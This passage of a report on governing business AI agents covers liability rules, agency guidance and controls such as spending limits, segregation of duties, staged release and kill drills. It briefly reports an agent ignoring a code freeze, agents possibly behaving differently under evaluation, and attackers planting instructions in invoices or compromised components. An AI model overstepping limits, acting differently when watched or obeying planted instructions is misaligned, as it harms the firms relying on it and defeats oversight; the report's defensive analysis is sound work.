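| UK Senior Managers Regime | The named manager | The firm broke a rule, and the manager did not take reasonable steps |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | The chief executive and finance chief | They knew the report did not comply |
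| Delaware's duty of oversight | Directors and officers | They acted in bad faith |

The first three rules work much as they did before, however many agents were involved. The last three depend on what a person did, knew or intended, and a manager who monitors thousands of automated actions may know nothing about the one that caused harm. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the court had to decide whether the program's owner had known that the trades were a mistake. It looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test is workable for software that follows fixed rules, but nobody writing an LLM agent's instructions can foresee every action it will take.

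It makes more sense to look for fault in the decision to give the agent its authority. Someone chose the payment limit, accepted the vendor's assurances and decided how often staff would check the results, all at human speed. The regulator judged Abarca on similar choices about a supplier. This approach would also make it harder to use delegation to avoid blame, as participants did in the experiments described earlier. It depends on regulators explaining which steps are reasonable for a system that acts alone, and so far the FCA has been more willing to give firms examples than standards.

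The law is least settled when agents from several companies complete one transaction. A customer's shopping agent might misread a price, a payment company's agent might accept the shopping agent's authority, and the bank's agent might release the money. Mills notes that existing payment rules assume human approval, and the UK government acknowledges in its plan that current frameworks don't make responsibility clear enough in these transactions. It recommends liability rules for agents' transactions and a standard way to verify each agent's identity. Until those exist, the customer may complain to three companies and find that each has logs in which its own agent appears to have followed instructions.

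## Which controls narrow the gap, and at what cost?

Most of the controls companies need for AI agents existed before the agents did. Finance departments have long capped individual spending, and IT departments have long tested backups. The cheapest control is to tell the agent what not to do, but it is also the weakest, as a Replit customer found when the agent ignored his code freeze. A limit works much better when separate software enforces it.

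### Five kinds of risk

The guidance that CISA and five partner agencies released in May 2026 sorts the risks of agents into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. Design and configuration risks come from a careless setup, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues a goal in an unintended way or an attacker manipulates it. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component or person caused a result.

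One failure can involve several categories. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a company whose agent handles customer support tickets. The company adds a scheduling component from another vendor without reviewing what the component can access. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent, still relying on permissions it checked at start-up, lets the attacker use sensitive account functions. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Narrower access, a fresh permission check for each request or a barrier between the agents could each have interrupted the attack, which is why the agencies recommend overlapping controls.

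| Control | Failure it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Register with named owners | A forgotten agent keeps its access after its project ends | Agents that nobody registered, unless other systems refuse them |
| Separate identity and minimal access | A thief who controls one agent can reach everything | Misuse of the access the agent does need |
| Segregation of duties | One deceived agent both accepts and pays a false invoice | Two agents that believe the same forgery |
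| Spending and rate limits | An error repeats thousands of times before anyone notices | Harm within the limit |
| Staged release | A fault reaches the whole company at once | Rare faults that a small trial doesn't reveal |
| Logs | Nobody can establish what the agent did | The harm itself |
| Tested way to stop | The agent carries on after staff spot a problem | Actions it has already taken |
| Rollback | A wrong change becomes permanent | Settled payments and leaked data |

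### Owners, identities and access

A register is most useful when each entry names someone accountable for the agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives companies broader advice than the six agencies' security guidance. It recommends tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A person is the best of the three because a specific person can be reached at night. If that person changes jobs, someone has to take over the agent or switch it off. Otherwise the agent keeps its working credentials with nobody monitoring it, like the abandoned pilots in the previous surveys.

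Separate identities also make agents easier to stop, because staff can block one without blocking the others. If five agents share an account, staff who suspect the invoice agent may hesitate to block it, because that would block the other four too.

Minimal access has to depend on who is asking. In the agencies' earlier example, an update agent with broad access erased firewall logs at the request of an insider who had no right to delete them. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the system had checked the insider's rights as well as the agent's, it would have refused the deletion.

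That check is hard to build when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents to do parts of a job. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems, which mostly assume one user with fixed permissions, handle both cases poorly.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how agents differ from other software and which standards need to change. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST wants to adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which gives one program limited access to another. The aim is to trace each action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the authority. The paper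 drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), written for a November conference talk on NIST's next steps. NIST has also published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). A company buying an agent now will still have to write its own identity requirements into the contract.

### Splitting the work

The six agencies suggest dividing an agent system into roles they call "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In a payment system, the reader would extract the amount and account number from an invoice, the orchestrator would decide what to do next, and the actuator would send the money. As with the divided security tool described earlier, an attacker who plants instructions in the invoice reaches only the reader. The agencies also want delegated authority to expire and agents to be unable to change their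 own privileges.

The agencies propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Suppose each of two approving agents misses 10% of forged invoices. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of forgeries get past both. But if the second agent misses 80% of the forgeries that the first one misses, 8% get past both, and the company is paying for a second agent that catches only a fifth of what the first one missed. Ordinary accounting software that compares the account number with the one on file may be a better second check, because persuasive wording has no effect on it.

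### Limits on amount and speed

Limits matter because an agent can repeat a mistake faster than staff can notice it. If each wrong action costs *v*, the agent takes *r* of them an hour, and it runs for *t* hours before someone stops it, the loss is

*v* × *r* × *t*.

An agent that sends €900 to the wrong account 20 times an hour for four hours loses €72,000. A limit of five payments an hour reduces the loss to €18,000, and so does an alarm that leads someone to stop the agent within an hour. With both, the loss is €4,500.

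A limit on total payments works best when the company knows the correct total in advance. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the ceiling and other limits, and blocks anything outside them. It also holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent sees only reference codes for employees. The ceiling would stop a doubled payroll, but it wouldn't detect two employees receiving each other's pay, because the total would still be correct.

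Rate limits also curb failures that involve no money. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a small flaw makes several agents keep replanning and passing vague tasks to one another until they overload the system. A limit on tool calls would interrupt that loop even if nobody understood its cause.

### Starting small

Staged release means giving an agent a few low-risk tasks first, then extending its authority as evidence accumulates. The agencies would also reduce its authority again after failures. They do not say how much evidence is enough, but statistics gives a rough minimum. If staff check *n* independent actions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below

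3/*n*.

A trial of 300 error-free payments shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is probably below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 error-free payments, and someone must have checked them properly.

The calculation assumes that later work resembles the trial. Invoices at the end of the financial year may differ, and fraudsters may ignore an agent until it controls enough money to be worth attacking. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. A vendor's update can also make old results less relevant. IMDA recommends defining in advance which changes trigger a new review, since a change to one agent can affect others that depend on it.

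### Logs, stopping and repair

Logs can help people stop an agent's next wrong action sooner, but they do not prevent the first. The agent must not be able to edit them. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records.

Closing an agent's program may not stop everything it started, because it may have created other agents that are still running or queued payments that the bank will process anyway. Staff therefore also need to withdraw its credentials and cancel its pending actions. A company can test this by starting a harmless task outside working hours and timing how long the duty team takes to halt everything connected with it. The drill should also establish who will pay suppliers while the agent is off. IMDA warns that a loss of staff skills can threaten business continuity, and people who have not matched an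 invoice for two years may struggle to resume the work at short notice.

A company also has to choose, for each action, what an agent does by default when its supervisors can't be reached. IMDA recommends refusing the action if the approval system fails or no approval policy covers it. Refusing is safe for a payment, which can usually wait, but could do harm when an agent is trying to isolate an infected machine.

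Teams need to practice rollback just as they need to practice stopping an AI system. A team that has never restored its database from a backup doesn't know whether it can. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as a bank transfer, the nearest substitute for rollback is a delay before the action takes effect.

### A rule for assigning autonomy

A company can use these controls to decide how far an agent may go with each kind of action. One workable rule has three steps.

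1. If staff can easily undo the action and the possible loss is small, start with the agent acting alone. If the action is hard to undo or the loss could be large, start with human monitoring. If both are true, start with human approval.
2. Move down one level if outsiders can influence what the agent reads, unless a check outside the agent confirms the action.
3. Move up one level if waiting for a person would cost more than a wrong action. Never do this for an action that is both hard to undo and potentially very costly.

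The possible loss is the total from every action the agent could take before someone stopped it, so tighter limits can change whether it counts as small. Each company has to set its own threshold, and the table uses €10,000.

| Task | Easy to undo? | Possible loss | Can outsiders influence it? | Is delay costly? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT: restart a crashed web server | Yes | Small | Hardly | Yes | Act alone |
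| IT: delete apparently unused storage | No | Large | Hardly | No | Act after approval |
| Security: isolate an office laptop at 3 a.m. | Yes | Small, with a limit of 20 an hour | Yes | Yes | Act alone |
| Security: give an account administrator rights | No, if an intruder copies data | Large | Yes | No | Suggest |
| Finance: match payments to the bank statement | Yes, until the books close | Small | Hardly | No | Act alone |
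| Finance: pay a known supplier's invoice below €10,000 | No | Small, with a limit per supplier | Yes, but software checks the order and account | No | Act under monitoring |

The laptop moves down a level because an attacker may have written the evidence, then moves back up because nobody is on duty. Administrator rights end up at the lowest level, so a person has to make the change.

The six agencies are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude paying any invoice. IMDA is more flexible. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, but it also describes systems that require approval only above a set amount. The agencies' caution makes sense for a power company or a defence contractor. For a business with good payment limits, it would mean paying people to approve thousands of small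 invoices they would barely read.

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses a similar rule for its own IT tickets. IMDA reports that the company scored each type of ticket by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

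Dayos's three questions leave out hostile input. The company treats a password reset as fully reversible, but if an intruder requests the reset and copies the finance director's email, changing the password again won't undo the theft. Dayos audits a sample of these tickets biweekly, so the intruder could have access for days before an audit. A rule that also considered who might be asking would send resets for senior staff and administrators to a person.

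### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose an agent pays 10,000 invoices a month. Of these, 9,500 average €1,000 and 500 average €30,000, so the company pays out €24.5 million. If 0.2% of the value goes to the wrong place, the expected loss is €49,000, of which €30,000 comes from the large invoices. A reviewer who checks only those 500 and catches 80% of the errors prevents €24,000 of the loss, leaving €25,000.

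Whether a review is worth its cost depends on the size of the invoice. If a share *e* of the value goes astray, the reviewer catches a share *d* of that, and each review costs *k*, reviewing an invoice pays for itself when its value exceeds

*k*/(*ed*).

If a review takes ten minutes and the reviewer's time costs €40 an hour, each review costs €6.67 (*k*) and the break-even invoice is about €4,200. The table adds the cost of the reviewer's time to the expected loss.

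| Arrangement | Expected loss | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | €49,000 | €0 | €49,000 |
| Review the 500 large invoices, catching 80% of errors | €25,000 | €3,333 | €28,333 |
| Review the 500 large invoices, catching 39% | €37,300 | €3,333 | €40,633 |
| Review all 10,000, catching 80% | €9,800 | €66,667 | €76,467 |

Reviewing everything costs more than doing nothing, even assuming, generously, that the reviewer stays equally alert through 1,667 hours of work. The 80% catch rate is also optimistic, because reviewers missed so many errors in the experiments described earlier. At a 39% catch rate, reviewing the large invoices still saves more than it costs.

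These figures assume that errors fall at random on large and small invoices, but a fraudster chooses the size of each false invoice. If the company reviews only invoices above €10,000, someone who gets a false supplier into the system can send twenty invoices for €9,500 each and collect €190,000 in a month without any review. That is ten times the €19,000 the company expected to lose from errors in small invoices.

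A cumulative limit closes this route by adding up a supplier's invoices. Suppose a person must approve any payment that would take a supplier's total above €10,000 in thirty days. The first false invoice goes through, but the second would bring the total to €19,000, so the system holds it. If the reviewer recognises the fraud and blocks the supplier, the company loses €9,500.

Approving the supplier once instead of reviewing each payment would undo much of this protection. If the reviewer has an 80% chance of spotting the fraud, the expected loss is €45,600 when one mistaken approval lifts the limit for the rest of the month, and about €11,900 when every later invoice gets a fresh review with the same chance of detection. A real reviewer who has approved a supplier once will probably trust it more the next time, so the true figure would lie between the two.

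The fraudster can respond by creating twenty suppliers that each send one invoice. The company then needs a shared limit on payments to all new suppliers. At €20,000 a month, that limit would let two of the invoices through and hold the third. Counting payments by bank account as well as by name would expose suppliers that share an account. The company should also treat an old supplier as new when its bank details change, or the fraudster can take over one that the company already trusts.

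Cumulative limits also delay payments to honest suppliers. A courier that sends thirty invoices of €500 would reach a €10,000 limit after the twentieth, and the system would hold the other ten. The finance department can give the courier a higher limit based on last year's bills, but someone has to set and maintain hundreds of these limits.

### What the controls cost

Delay is probably the drawback of controls that managers notice most. In IBM (2026), the November survey mentioned earlier, 75% of executives responsible for AI said that governance, risk or compliance delays AI-driven action. The IBM Institute for Business Value and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 of these executives in 33 countries and territories between April and June. The figure doesn't measure how long the delays were or how many were justified. Both an hour spent stopping a fraudulent payment and a month spent waiting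 for a committee count as delays. The respondents are also responsible for getting AI working, so they have more reason than an auditor to notice what slows it down.

Some delay comes from confusion about who may decide. In the same survey, 73% had defined where human oversight is non-negotiable, but only 61% said that decision rights over AI were clear and consistently applied. At least 12% therefore had the first without the second. At such a company, an agent may correctly stop to ask for approval, then wait because nobody knows who should give it.

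A short delay for review can cost more than the errors the review prevents. Suppose the suppliers of the 500 large invoices, which total €15 million a month, offer a 2% discount for payment within ten days. The discounts are worth €300,000 a month. If review makes the company miss the deadline on 8% of the invoices by value, it loses €24,000 in discounts, as much as the review saved. The finance department could avoid this by reviewing the invoices closest to their deadline first.

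Matching the amount of review to the risk also reduces delay. IMDA reports that MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review, those in the middle go through an established impact assessment, and those at the highest level need technical checks that enforce policy while the agents run. MSD also confines agents built into vendors' products to those products by default. This limits the damage a vendor's agent can do, but staff have to copy information between systems by hand, or build a connection and get it approved.

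Dayos's experience suggests that a company can keep controls and still save money. It retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year, while keeping engineers in charge of the riskier tickets. But Dayos sells the platform it built the agent on, and the figure doesn't include the engineers' time for approvals and audits, or the cost of any mistakes.

The agencies suggest simplifying or eliminating the task, a cheaper option that companies easily overlook. A company that replaces a courier's 30 invoices with one monthly bill has 29 fewer payments to automate, limit and review.

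### Do better controls permit more delegation?

Vendors often argue that controls are worth the expense because they let companies delegate more. IBM describes a "high-impact" group of executives whose organisations report stronger results from AI. In that group, 96% said AI outputs can trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of the other executives. The high-impact group was also nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations. EY likewise found that organisations with full controls were more willing to delegate.

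Both findings fit the claim, but well-run companies may have both good controls and capable agents. Companies may also have delegated first and added controls after something went wrong. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) points out that IBM's analysis found associations but did not establish that the practices caused the results. In the high-impact group, 94% to 96% reported each of several quite different practices. Answers this uniform may mean that some respondents agreed with whatever sounded like good management.

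An earlier IBM study found that companies that build governance and financial control into their AI systems have operating margins 18% higher, according to CIO Dive. Controls on agents can hardly explain so large a difference in a whole company's profitability. If better management or a stronger market position explains the margins, it could also explain much of the extra delegation.

If a board will accept a loss of €18,000 from a runaway payment agent, and staff need four hours to stop it, the agent's payment limit can be no higher than €4,500 an hour. If a better alarm cuts the four hours to one, the board can raise the limit to €18,000 an hour without increasing the possible loss. The company can then delegate more, but it is no safer than before. Keeping the old limit would instead reduce the possible loss to €4,500.

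A large company could test the claim by introducing controls in stages, in random order. It could give cumulative limits and better alarms to a randomly chosen half of its offices first, then count wrong payments, delays and payments made without approval in both halves for three months. With 10,000 invoices a month and errors in 0.2% of them, it would expect about 30 wrong payments in each half if the controls had no effect. If the controls halved the errors, the difference between 30 and 15 would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The company would have to keep the agents' authority constant during the test, then let managers change it in a second round to see whether those with better controls delegate more.
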